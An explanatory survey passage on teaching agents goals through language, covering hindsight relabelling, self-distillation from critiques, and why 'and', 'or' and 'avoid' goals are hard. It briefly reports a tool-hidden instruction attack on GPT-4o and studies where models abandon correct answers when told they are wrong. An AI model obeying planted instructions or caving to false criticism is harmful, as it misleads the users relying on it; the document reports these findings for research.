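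Röder, Eppe and Wermter (2022), in *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, moved the method from grids to a simulated robot arm that had to touch one of two objects. They compared three agents. The first had no relabelling. The second had a program that, whenever the arm touched the wrong object, supplied the instruction matching what it had done. The third learned to describe its own behaviour, using a network that read the whole sequence of states and not just the last one.

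With few colours and shapes, the three agents performed similarly. In the hardest version, with nine colours, three shapes and 81 instructions, the agent that described its own behaviour succeeded about 65% of the time, the agent without relabelling about 40%, and the agent with the perfect teacher about 30%. A separate table in the paper lists lower figures for the same version, 40% for the self-describing agent and 22% for the one with the perfect teacher, so it is more certain that the self-describing agent did better than how much better it did.

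The correct descriptions helped less than the learned ones, which is odd because the learned ones got only 70% to 85% of words right. Röder and colleagues suggest that errors may add useful variety. They also point out that relabelling treats every failure as a misunderstanding, as if an agent that touched the blue cube had taken "green" to mean "blue". If the agent understood the instruction but moved badly, rewarding it for "reach the blue cube" reinforces a clumsy movement. This could explain why the perfect teacher didn't help, but it less easily explains why the imperfect one did, because that teacher relabelled the same kind of failure. The question remains open, since each agent had only five runs and no experiment deliberately varied the errors. In Cideron and colleagues' grid, however, perfect descriptions worked best.

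### Pretrained models as teachers

A pretrained model can describe attempts before the agent has had any successes. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, used one to teach vision-language-action models. The robot attempts an instruction eight times. If the average reward is below 0.8, a vision-language model takes a video of one failure and writes an instruction of fewer than 20 words that describes what the robot did. The model then checks all eight attempts against this new instruction and gives each a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure or 0.5 if the outcome is unclear. All eight attempts need the same instruction because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares them with one another.

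GRPO also assumes that the policy was following the instruction now attached to the attempt, which is no longer true after relabelling. The exact correction multiplies a ratio over every step so far, where o is the camera image:

∏ₛ π(aₛ | oₛ, g′) / π(aₛ | oₛ, g)

Each ratio compares how likely the robot's action is under the new instruction with how likely it is under the old one. If every ratio were 0.94, the product after 100 steps would be about 0.002, so the attempt would hardly count. In the actual runs, the median product was about two trillionths. Xu and colleagues therefore use only the ratio for the current step. This introduces a small bias but keeps training stable.

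In simulated household scenes with unfamiliar tasks, relabelling matched the best performance of plain GRPO with about a fifth as many attempts. It also did better than GRPO with Robometer's scores for partial progress. The clearest case was "close the microwave", which the robot always failed at first. With plain GRPO, its success rate stayed at zero. With relabelling, the robot learned from its attempts how to do tasks like "Pull the microwave door open" and "Put the mug inside the microwave", and its success rate at closing the door eventually reached 94%. By then it no longer reached for the mug when asked to close the door, so learning the other tasks had not kept it from learning the requested one.

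A physical robot arm was told to "put the green container in the bowl", but it often grasped a roll of tape whatever the instruction, much like the policies that ignore the object's name. Plain GRPO counts such an attempt only as a failure, while relabelling it as "move the tape to the bowl" makes it an example of what "tape" refers to. After 160 attempts, the success rate had risen from zero to 56% with relabelling and to 22% without it.

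Writing text is an easier case for language models, because a failed answer often satisfies part of the request. Suppose a user requests a two-paragraph critique, all in capitals, with a label on each paragraph. If the answer lacks only the labels, deleting that requirement leaves a request that the answer fulfils. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, give the answer a reward of 0 under the full request and 1 under the shortened one, so the model can learn which requirement it missed. On IFEval, a test of such requests, this method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 71.2% to 83.6%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 77.6% when it rewarded only perfect answers and 79.1% when it gave partial credit. A stronger 4-billion-parameter model gained little over partial credit on the same test (86.3% against 85.8%), but more on a harder one (40.5% against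 36.9%).

Agents that use websites and other tools fail in more varied ways. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, describes an agent that compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the price limit. The agent fails the request, but its comparison is sound and would answer a different one. One language model summarises what such a run achieved, writes a request to fit it and rates its own confidence, and a model from another company checks the match. Ding then fine-tunes an agent on the relabelled runs, so it learns from recorded examples rather than by trial and error. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 successful runs alone completed 17.8% of new web tasks. Adding 2,144 relabelled failures raised this to 26.5%. Relabelling all 3,000 failed runs, including those the checks rejected, cost $2.98. Two further rounds, using failures from the improved agents, raised the completion rate only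 to 28.2%, and the share of failures that passed the checks fell each time.

Some agents keep the relabelled experience as notes and leave the model's weights unchanged. Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, let the model rewrite the steps as well as the goal. In one attempt, an agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way. It wrote down a route to the star, which it had never tried to reach. An agent given 40 of these routes reached the object with 34 of them. Only two of the six failures came from impossible steps in the route. Across ten such worlds, the notes raised the average reward by 80% over an agent without them. In a second test, where the agent had to find out which colleagues held a piece of information, it answered slightly more accurately with general reflections on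 past attempts than with rewritten attempts.

*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) reports that relabelling failed runs as successful attempts at other tasks improved success on all its benchmarks. The paper explains that relabelling changes the notes a model writes when it reviews a run, from what went wrong to what to do.

### What a wrong description costs

The learned and pretrained teachers all make mistakes, and the agent learns from a wrong description that it succeeded at something it did not do. Cideron and colleagues measured the effect by corrupting a perfect teacher's descriptions. Each description named four attributes of an object, and they changed each attribute to another value with a fixed probability. When that probability was 50%, only one description in 16 was entirely right, yet the agent did about 80% as well as with perfect descriptions. Even when the probability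 was 80%, the agent did better than plain DQN.

Agents can tolerate so much error partly because it is random. If half the descriptions of blue balls have the wrong colour, but the wrong colours vary, "blue" is still the most common colour word for them. Errors also mattered less in this task because, on average, fewer than two attributes were enough to identify the right object.

Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among groups so that they no longer matched what the robot had done, but left the attempts and rewards unchanged. Success at closing the microwave fell from 94% to zero. The robot had no successes of its own at first, so it depended completely on the relabelled attempts.

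Ding's experiments lie between these extremes. People inspected samples of the relabelled runs to estimate how many requests did not fit.

| Training data for the 7-billion-parameter model | Wrong requests | Success on new web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | – | 17.8% |
| Plus failures, checked by two different models | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| Plus failures, checked by one model | 5.9% | 25.7% |
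| Plus failures, without the confidence threshold | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| Plus failures, with random requests | not measured | 20.4% |

Success falls as errors rise, but the errors may not account for the whole difference, because removing a check also changes which runs are included. Even random requests gave a better result than successful runs alone, so some of the benefit must come from seeing more examples of how to operate a website, whatever the request.

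One safeguard is to let the teacher give no description. Xu and colleagues' model may answer "Nothing" if the gripper touched no object, because otherwise it tends to describe an accidental movement as a task. Removing this option slowed learning, as did removing the "unsure" reward or the list of objects in the scene. But a filter can be too strict. In Ding's samples, more than a third of the rejected web runs had valid descriptions.

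Consistent errors are probably more harmful than random ones, because the agent cannot average them out. If a teacher always called the upper drawer "the middle drawer", each relabelled attempt would strengthen the same mistake. Xu and colleagues use one model both to write the instruction and to check it, so a misreading of the scene could pass both steps. Ding's use of two models from different companies offers some protection, with 2.9% of accepted requests wrong, compared with 4.4% when the same model checked each request twice.

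## Learning from corrections and critiques

A description of what the agent did turns a failed attempt into a success at some other goal, whereas a critique tells the agent what was wrong with its attempt at the original goal or what to do next. If a robot has opened the upper drawer, for example, a person can tell it to try the one below. But the next attempt may succeed only because of that correction. If the robot opens the upper drawer again the following day, it has learned to follow corrections but not to do the task. To remove this dependence, researchers add a training step, known as internalising the feedback, so that the agent keeps the benefit of the feedback when it acts unaided.

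### Taking one correction after another

In *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning*, Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained agents to improve over a series of attempts, with a correction after each one. In one of their two simulated worlds, the agent has to carry an object from one of six rooms to a marked square in another. The rooms have coloured doors, and the agent can't see through them when they are closed. An instruction such as "Move green triangle to green square" does not specify which rooms the object and the square are in. After each attempt, a program corrects the agent by naming the first of the task's five steps that it failed to complete, such as "enter the blue room".

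The agent receives the instruction, its current view and a summary of all its earlier attempts and corrections. The researchers first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an expert for each practice task. The agent then attempted these tasks, and the expert supplied the best action for every state the agent reached. The agent learned to choose those actions, given the corrections so far. On a new task, the agent needs no reward, and its weights stay the same while the summary changes from one attempt to the next.

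The table shows the average share of a new task that the agents completed. In the second world, a gripper pushes a block towards a target that the instruction describes only roughly. Completion there is the share of the starting distance to the target that the block covers.

| World | No correction | 1 correction | 3 corrections | 5 corrections | Full information at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
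| Six rooms | 6.6% | 46% | 73% | 82% | 73% |
| Pushing blocks | 65% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 96% |

An agent that learned each new task from rewards alone needed more than 1,000 attempts to perform similarly, although it eventually did better. The content of the corrections made a large difference. After five corrections, agents completed 56% of the six-room task when told the compass direction of the next goal, but only 9% when given remarks like "you are in the wrong room".

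Without corrections, however, the agent completed 6.6% of the task, about the same as an agent trained on instructions alone (7.5%). Practice on 1,700 tasks with corrections had not made it better at working without them. This is partly because an agent can internalise feedback only if some of it remains true later. In this task the objects are in different rooms each time, so a correction such as "enter the blue room" doesn't help in the next building.

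### Coaching an agent until it needs no coach

Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, added a step that removes the need for a teacher. They used BabyAI's grid rooms and two kinds of maze, one for a moving point and one for a four-legged "ant" robot.

The agent starts with easy tasks and simple advice, such as which way to move, and earns a reward for following the advice. This is quicker to learn than a whole task. A coach then guides the agent through a new task. A separate policy, which never receives the advice, learns to imitate the coached agent by maximizing

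average of log π(a | s, g)

where a is the action that the coached agent took in state s while pursuing goal g. This policy then has to do the task alone.

Giving advice at every step is tiring, so a coach would rather name a point to head for or a subgoal like "Open the blue door". But agents learned to follow some of these forms of advice slowly or not at all from reward. Watkins and colleagues therefore guided an agent that already understood simple advice, recorded its actions, and trained another policy to produce the same actions from the more abstract advice. Agents also learned much faster from a target's position relative to themselves than from its coordinates on the map, although either can be worked out from the other.

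To compare methods, the researchers counted each piece of advice, demonstrated action or reward as one unit of supervision. Across four new point mazes, coaching needed about an eighth as many units as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as many as reinforcement learning with frequent rewards. These totals include the units used to teach the agent to understand advice. That initial teaching reduces total supervision only if the agent then learns enough new tasks, and the ant would probably need many more than the three mazes it was tested on. In two of the ant's mazes, reinforcement learning became nearly perfect after a million units, whereas the coached agents stopped improving before they reached that level of performance.

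### Training the first answer on the second

Language models can already read a critique, so they can skip the first of these steps. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model answer a problem. A 235-billion-parameter model wrote a critique of under 200 words, and the smaller model answered again. In the test, the smaller model had to answer without a critique.

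In one puzzle, the model had to find the shortest path through a grid with blocked cells. Early in training, it moved one cell to the right, wrongly concluded that it could not go down from there, and answered "infeasible". The critique pointed out that the cell below was open and recommended checking all four directions from every cell. The model then correctly answered "right, down, down, down". Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it got stuck answering "infeasible" to every puzzle of this kind.

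The obvious method is to reward both answers. On the path puzzle, this taught the model to revise, raising the accuracy of second answers to 84%, but first answers reached only 38%, the same as without critiques.

Song and colleagues instead train the model to give its second answer in response to the original question. This is called self-distillation, because the model with the critique acts as a teacher for the same model without it. Each update has the form

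A × ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀)

where x₀ is the question without the critique and y₁ is the second answer. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the change in the weights that would make this answer more likely. The advantage A sets the size and direction of the change, and equals the reward for the second answer minus a baseline.

GRPO would normally use the average reward of the group's second answers as the baseline. Suppose the model answers a question eight times, and each second answer, written after a critique, has a 95% chance of being correct. All eight second answers are then correct with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. In those groups every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0, so the model gets no update, even if all eight first answers were wrong. If better critiques raised the 95% to 99%, about 92% of groups would give no update.

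The solution is to use the average reward of the first answers as the baseline. If two of the eight were correct, the baseline is 0.25, so a correct second answer has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one has −0.25. When all the second answers are correct, the update now disappears only if all the first answers were correct too.

As with relabelled robot attempts, an exact update would also have to correct for the model having written its second answer under a different prompt, one that included the critique. On one set of competition problems, the answer's probabilities with and without the critique typically differed by a factor of around 10⁶², and training with the correction was unstable. Song and colleagues therefore leave out the correction and accept some bias.

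Their other method trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer, alongside reinforcement learning on both answers. To predict that a critic will object to an unproved assumption, the model has to represent where its reasoning fails. The model can learn this from wrong answers too. In their analysis of a simplified case, a model that learns from reward alone and succeeds on 1% of its answers needs on the order of 100 answers to estimate reliably how to change in even one respect.

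The table shows the accuracy of first answers without a critique. LitBench, a test of story writing, has scores out of 10.

| Test | Before training | Reward for a single answer | Reward for both answers | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
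| Binary Matrix (distances in a grid) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME24 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains are largest on two of the puzzles, where the same program generated the training and test problems. On Binary Matrix, rewarding both answers was almost enough. The gains in competition mathematics are much smaller. On AIME24, which has only 30 problems, the differences amount to less than one problem.

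When the researchers replaced the critique with a sentence that only said whether the answer was correct, self-distillation worked less well, so the explanations mattered. Some of the gain may still have come from the knowledge of the critic, which was about 30 times larger than the model being trained. The researchers did not compare against a model trained directly on the critic's solutions.

Predicting feedback does not always help this much. Watkins and colleagues also trained agents to predict the advice, but these agents did only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) combined prediction with self-distillation in language-model agents, and each made the other more effective. With prediction but no self-distillation, the agents did worse than the original model on both benchmarks. Prediction seems to need pairing with a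 method that trains the agent's choices directly.

### Finding the words that went wrong

Self-distillation can also work without a second answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, take the answer the model has already given and calculate the probability of each token twice, with and without the feedback o in the prompt:

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ]

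Here x is the conversation so far and yᵢ is the i-th token of the answer. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Given the complaint, "YES" is still a likely start, but the comma after it is not. If the comma's probability fell from 0.6 to 0.1, its advantage would be log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, and training would make the model less likely to continue past "YES". A single reward for the whole answer would have penalised "YES" too, even though it was correct.

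How much a model benefits from feedback depends on what the feedback contains. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared a step-by-step critique of the model's own reasoning with a correct reference solution. Training with the critique gave a score 5.27 points higher than training with the solution, and 16.11 points higher than training on reward alone. They found that the critique changed only the tokens where the reasoning failed. A reference solution may take a different route from the model's, so it presumably also discourages steps that were fine.

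The model may also be poor at using feedback, which would make it a poor teacher for itself. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore trains the teacher as well. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on science questions from 74.87% to 78.14%, using critiques the model wrote of its own failures.

### A language coach for a robot

In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to robots in simulated kitchens. They tested a VLA and a "world action model", which predicts the next video frames together with the movements. On single skills, such as opening a cabinet, the VLA succeeded in 86.2% of attempts and the world action model in 79.2%. Both often stalled partway through longer tasks, and 97% of the time they made no further progress in the next 320 steps.

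The coach is an off-the-shelf vision-language model with 27 billion parameters. Before each short sequence of movements, it uses the camera images to pick the first unfinished step from a prepared list, such as "Turn on the front right burner of the stove." The robot receives this step in place of the full instruction and produces all the movements itself.

Naming the correct step raised stalled robots' chance of completing it within 320 steps from about 3% to 13%, a 4.6-fold increase, but most stalls continued. The content of the sentence was clearly responsible for the improvement, because paraphrasing the full instruction made almost no difference and naming a wrong step made the robots less successful than leaving the instruction unchanged.

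To build the coaching into the world action model, the researchers ran the model with the coach from 1,800 starting situations and kept the 694 attempts that succeeded. A third of these began in situations where the robot had failed on its own. The researchers replaced the coach's sentences in the records with the full task instruction, then trained the model on the edited records mixed with human demonstrations. The table shows success on 18 long tasks in unfamiliar kitchens.

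| Training | Coach present in the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | No | 47.4% |
| None beyond the original model | Yes | 41.9% |
| More human demonstrations | No | 49.4% |
| The robot's own unaided successes | No | 51.9% |
| Coached successes, coach sees images | No | 56.8% |
| Coached successes, coach reads the simulator's state | No | 59.3% |

The coach's presence in the test lowered success by 5.5 points. The coach rescued 28.7% of the attempts that the robot would have failed alone, which by itself should have added about 15 points. The robot must therefore have failed more than two fifths of the attempts it had completed without help, partly by chance but also because the coach redirected it. Training used only the successful attempts, so it left out most of the harm the coach did. Relabelling also mattered. When the records kept the coach's sentences,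 success was 51.7%, no better than after training on the robot's own successes.

The method needs a list of steps for each task and a reliable test of success. The simulation provided both. Tao and colleagues did not try the method on a physical robot.

### When the critique is wrong

A model trained on full critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately, even when the critic is wrong. Tayal and colleagues cite 2024 work by Sharma and colleagues for this risk. Models that criticise their own work tend to miss the same errors they made when producing it.

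*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) measured this deference by telling a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. At the last of three training stages, the model answered 41.6% of questions correctly before the message. It then treated the message as an order to change its answer, abandoning 32.3% of its correct answers and fixing only 6.4% of its wrong ones, which would bring its accuracy down to about 32%.

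A critique that gives reasons is less likely than a bare verdict to make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), the word "incorrect" on its own made GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 abandon about 30% of their correct answers. Adding a critique from the benchmark reduced this to 6.1% for GPT-4 Turbo and 14.3% for GPT-5.2. Neither model abandoned a correct answer after a critique of its reasoning with no verdict. Such critiques also fixed fewer errors, with GPT-4 Turbo correcting 55.9% of its wrong answers, compared with 81.8% after "incorrect" alone.

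In training, a reward can protect a model from many bad critiques. If a critique misleads Song and colleagues' model into a wrong second answer, that answer earns a reward of 0, so its advantage cannot be positive and the model does not learn to repeat it. Their other method lacks this protection because it trains the model to predict the critique even when the critique is wrong.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, filter the critiques. To test whether a weak model can help a stronger one, they had a 3.8-billion-parameter model critique a 14-billion-parameter one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the strong model gave 16 answers to each question. At least one was correct for 83.8% of questions without critiques and 90.4% with them. When the researchers reused critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, the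 figure fell to 83.3%. On the IFEval test of detailed requests, even these harmful critiques gave better results than none, perhaps because a second try alone helps.

For training, Jin and colleagues keep a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. Someone or something has to check that answer, so the filter does not yet work for the problems that motivate their research, which are too hard for the supervisor to judge.

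Training can also include false feedback. *COBALT* (2026) did this for a model that writes programs and revises them after seeing test results. The model became more robust to wrong test results but did slightly worse on hard new problems. In 50 cases where it failed to follow correct feedback, it usually tried to but made the wrong edit. In nine, its reasoning included doubts such as "Maybe the feedback is wrong".

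Deliberate deception is harder to deal with. An agent that improves by acting on what it reads gives an attacker a way to change its behaviour. Tayal and colleagues mention an attack that hid instructions in an agent's tools and succeeded against GPT-4o 96.7% of the time.

### Feedback from people

Most of this evidence comes from artificial teachers. A program wrote all the corrections in the experiments by Co-Reyes and colleagues, who call them "fake language". Language models wrote the critiques in the studies by Song and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues. Language models also chose the robot's next step in CoachSI.

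Watkins and colleagues also tested human coaches, researchers at their own university. Each coached an agent for 30 minutes by clicking on the screen, so even these agents did not learn from a person's words. They ran only two trials per condition with the ant and three in BabyAI. The coached ants did about as well as agents given roughly 3,000 more units of scripted reward. In BabyAI, the coached agents did slightly worse on average than agents trained on human demonstrations.

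The main evidence on feedback written by people comes from Kleine Buening and colleagues, who trained four models on 14,000 real conversations between people and earlier chatbots, taken from the WildChat collection. The conversations contained about 50,000 usable follow-up messages, and nobody labelled the messages or scored the answers. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five measures. Its score rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval and from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of another system. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding problems. The other two models gained less than 2 points on every measure. These gains are far smaller than those on the puzzles, but the conditions were also harder because the users were replying to other models' answers, not those of the model being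 trained. The researchers used simulated users to test whether a model could adapt to one person's preferences over time.

A user's message can combine a correction, a preference and a new request, as *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out. Someone might write, "The date is wrong, I prefer short answers, and now translate it into French." A model that treated the whole message as a critique of its first answer might start translating texts into French without being asked. The correction applies to everyone, the preference to one user, and the translation request only to that conversation. The paper's method, SLIFT, tries to learn each part only within its scope.

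## Why "and", "or" and "avoid" make goals harder to learn

Instructions often have several parts. An agent that can already walk to any coloured square may still fail at a compositional goal such as "Reach red goal and Reach blue goal". Combining the parts changes how often the agent succeeds by luck, what it must remember, and whether exploring is worth the risk.

### Success by luck

Suppose an untrained agent, moving at random, reaches the red square in 20% of attempts, the blue square in 20%, and avoids lava in 50%. If these events are independent, the chance of achieving an "and" goal is the product of the chances of its parts. The agent fails an "or" goal only if it misses both squares.

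| Goal | Chance of success | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 20% | 5 |
| Red or blue | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% | about 3 |
| Red and blue | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 25 |
| Red and blue and avoid lava | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2% | 50 |
| Avoid lava | 50% | 2 |

Standing still would raise the last figure to 100% and lower all the others to zero. Each additional "and" makes a random agent less likely to succeed by chance. If it had to reach five squares, with a 20% chance of reaching each, it would succeed about once in 3,125 attempts.

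The parts of a real goal are rarely independent. On the board that Chan and colleagues used for compositional goals, an attempt ends when the agent touches lava or reaches a second goal square. Any attempt that reaches both red and blue has therefore avoided lava, so adding "avoid lava" to "red and blue" doesn't make the goal harder.

Language models can succeed at a combined task more or less often than the product of their success rates on its parts. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests whether teams of models can work out how to share information. Teams succeeded 79% of the time when the task required one cut. If cuts were independent, teams would succeed on tasks with five cuts 0.79⁵, or 31%, of the time. They succeeded 52% of the time because they could reuse the way of communicating that had worked for the first cut. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compared results for 231 pairs of writing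 instructions with the product of their separate success rates. Fifteen pairs were impossible to satisfy, such as "at most 50 words" with "at least 150". Of the rest, about 12% failed in combination significantly more often than the product predicts. For example, the model never combined exactly five bullet points with a section on assumptions, although the two are compatible.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found that 15 models given eight requirements met each one 40.7% of the time on average, but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. The paper attributes the drop to the probabilities of meeting each requirement multiplying together. However, multiplying the average rate gives 0.407⁸, or 0.08%, and the observed rate is about 75 times higher. Averaging across models probably explains part of the gap, since a model that meets each requirement 70%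 of the time would meet all eight in nearly 6% of its answers.

### Too many goals, and too many true descriptions

Three facts about an attempt (whether the agent reached red, reached blue and touched lava) allow 2³, or 8, outcomes. A goal counts each outcome as a success or a failure, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible goals. With n facts there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible goals, which is 65,536 for four facts and about 4.3 billion for five. No training set can cover them all, so an agent has to work out new combinations from parts it knows. Tayal and colleagues call this the open challenge in teaching agents goals through language.

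Having 256 possible goals also makes hindsight relabelling harder for the teacher. Each goal has an opposite that succeeds exactly when it fails, so any outcome satisfies exactly half of the goals, or 128. If the agent reached red, missed blue and stayed off lava, then "red", "red or blue", "avoid lava" and "red but not blue" are all true. The teacher has to choose among them, and a vague description conveys little about what the agent achieved, while a complete one may not match any goal the agent will ever receive.

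*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) compared three ways of describing a goal in planning puzzles. One gave the full final state, another gave facts about particular objects ("block A is on block B"), and a third left the objects unnamed ("some block is on another"). In a puzzle domain called Reward, agents solved none of 100 test problems with full states, 72 with named objects and 58 with unnamed ones. In a variant of that domain, they solved 26 with full states, 78 with named objects and 85 with unnamed ones. In a third domain, however, full states slightly outperformed unnamed objects.

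### "And" needs memory

Suppose an agent must visit both red and blue, starting in the middle of a corridor three squares long with red at the left end and blue at the right. If its policy assigns one fixed move to each position and it first goes left to red, it will go left again whenever it returns to the middle, so it never reaches blue. Choosing at random in the middle would eventually get it to both ends but waste moves.

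Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*. They add two numbers to the state, which record the best result so far on each goal, and prove that no further history would help in a world without randomness. On the grid, a mark for "red done" and another for "blue done" are enough. But each mark doubles the number of situations the agent has to learn about, so the two together raise it from 81 squares to 324 combinations of square and marks.

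Rewards can also favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each of the two squares. A policy that heads only for red and gets there 90% of the time averages 0.9. A policy that tries for both, reaching both in 40% of attempts and neither in the rest, averages 0.8. Training would favour the first policy, which never achieves "red and blue". Sharpless and colleagues instead score an attempt by the worse of its two results, so success at one goal cannot make up for failure at the other. They tested their method against ten others on simulated robots and aircraft. Most of the others often achieved one of two objectives, but few reliably achieved both on the harder tasks.

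An agent also can't simply blend what it would do for each part of a goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe a rat with one good route to a big cheese and a small blue one, and another to the big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. The way an agent achieves the first part can also rule out the second. In one of Sharpless and colleagues' tasks, a one-legged hopping robot has to jump into one target without diving, or it cannot go on to the other.

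### "Or" needs a comparison

An "or" goal is easier to achieve by luck, but the agent may settle on the worse option. If the goal is "reach red or blue" and the agent happens to reach blue first, it earns its reward there and may keep returning to blue even when red is closer or safer. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with the goal "reach green or yellow, and never touch blue". On the paper's map, yellow is the safer choice, but many earlier methods cannot plan for that.

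The comparison has to include whatever comes after the choice. In an example from Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, an agent must go to either the top-left or the bottom-right room, then to the top-right room, while avoiding an obstacle. No path leads directly from the bottom-right room to the top-right one, and the instruction does not reveal this. Their algorithm trains a policy for each leg of a route and gives the leg a cost:

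cost = −log P(the policy completes this leg)

The success probabilities of a route's legs multiply, so their negative logarithms add up, and the route with the lowest total is the most likely to succeed. Suppose the agent reaches the top-left room 90% of the time and completes the next leg 80% of the time, while the figures through the bottom-right room are 99% and 10%. The totals are about 0.33 and 2.31. The agent is more likely to complete the first leg if it heads for the bottom-right room, but the whole route succeeds 72% of the time through the top-left room and only about 10% through the other.

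The wording of an instruction is a poor guide to how hard each option is to carry out. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (2022) considers the task "reach D by going through A and then B, or by going through C". An earlier method rewards the agent whenever the number of remaining logical steps falls. At the start, the shortest option has two steps, C and D. After A, two steps still remain, B and D, so the agent earns a reward for reaching C but not for reaching A. It therefore favours C, even on a map where that route is much longer. In a robot mission from *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (2024), one option is to visit three places while always avoiding a fourth, and the other is to visit three different places with nothing to avoid. The first option is better despite having more conditions, because only that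 one can succeed with certainty.

For some "or" goals, no reward based only on the current situation and move will work. Abel and Ho recount a 2021 theorem that certain sets of acceptable policies have no such reward. An example is the goal "turn left at both junctions or right at both." Suppose left and right earn a and b at the first junction, and c and d at the second. Both acceptable totals, a + c and b + d, would have to exceed both unacceptable totals, a + d and b + c. This is impossible because each pair of totals adds up to a + b + c + d. The reward at the second junction therefore has to depend on the agent's move at the first, which again requires memory.

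### "Avoid" favours doing nothing

Once the agent has reached red, "reach red" stays true for the rest of the attempt. "Avoid lava" is true at the start, but a single step onto lava makes it permanently false, and it can't be confirmed until the attempt ends. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) therefore treats avoidance as a hard constraint, so success on other goals can't make up for violating it.

The agent also has to consider what happens after it reaches its goal. Sharpless and colleagues found that an agent trained to avoid obstacles only until it reached the target could end up in a position where a crash was unavoidable. And if an instruction allows a small risk, the best move can depend on what has already happened. For example, an agent that has already touched lava loses nothing more by crossing it again, while one that has not should perhaps go around. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary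 Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) proves that policies based only on the current state are not enough for problems of this kind.

Designers often discourage a forbidden event with a penalty, p. With the odds from the start of this example, an agent that explores for the red square earns on average

0.2 × 1 − 0.5 × p

An agent that stands still gets a reward of 0, so standing still is the better choice whenever p is above 0.4. With p at 0.5, a skilled agent that reached red in 95% of attempts and touched lava in 1% would get about 0.95, but an agent that stops exploring never learns the skill. The Frogger agent trained without advice similarly stayed put to avoid being hit. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that heavy penalties early in training can trap agents in this way.

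In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) measured the effect in 3D tasks built on Doom. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items scattered among poisonous ones. In Volcanic Venture, it jumps between platforms to collect items above lava. The researchers varied how heavily each violation counted against the reward.

| Weight of the penalty | Remedy Rush: reward | Remedy Rush: poisonous items taken | Volcanic Venture: reward | Volcanic Venture: health lost |
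|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 50.5 | 128.6 | 92.2 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 23.1 | 42.3 | 19.1 |
| 1.0 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 25.9 | 6.0 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 2.1 |

At the highest weight, the Remedy Rush agent avoided poison by collecting almost nothing. In another test, where a single violation ended the attempt or wiped out most of the agent's progress, two methods designed to limit violations earned almost no reward in most tasks. The exception was a climb down into a cave, where one method learned to reach the bottom almost without falling. Tomilin and colleagues suggest allowing some violations at first and gradually reducing the number to zero, but they did not test this.

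Relabelling can make the problem worse. An agent that never moves satisfies "avoid any lava", so a teacher who relabels the attempt with that goal rewards the agent for standing still.

### What English leaves open

The calculations above use one meaning for each connective, but English speakers use more than one. "And" implies an order in "get the key and open the door" but not in "buy milk and bread." "Red or blue" may or may not allow both. At the odds used above, a random agent succeeds 36% of the time if both are allowed and 32% if they are not.

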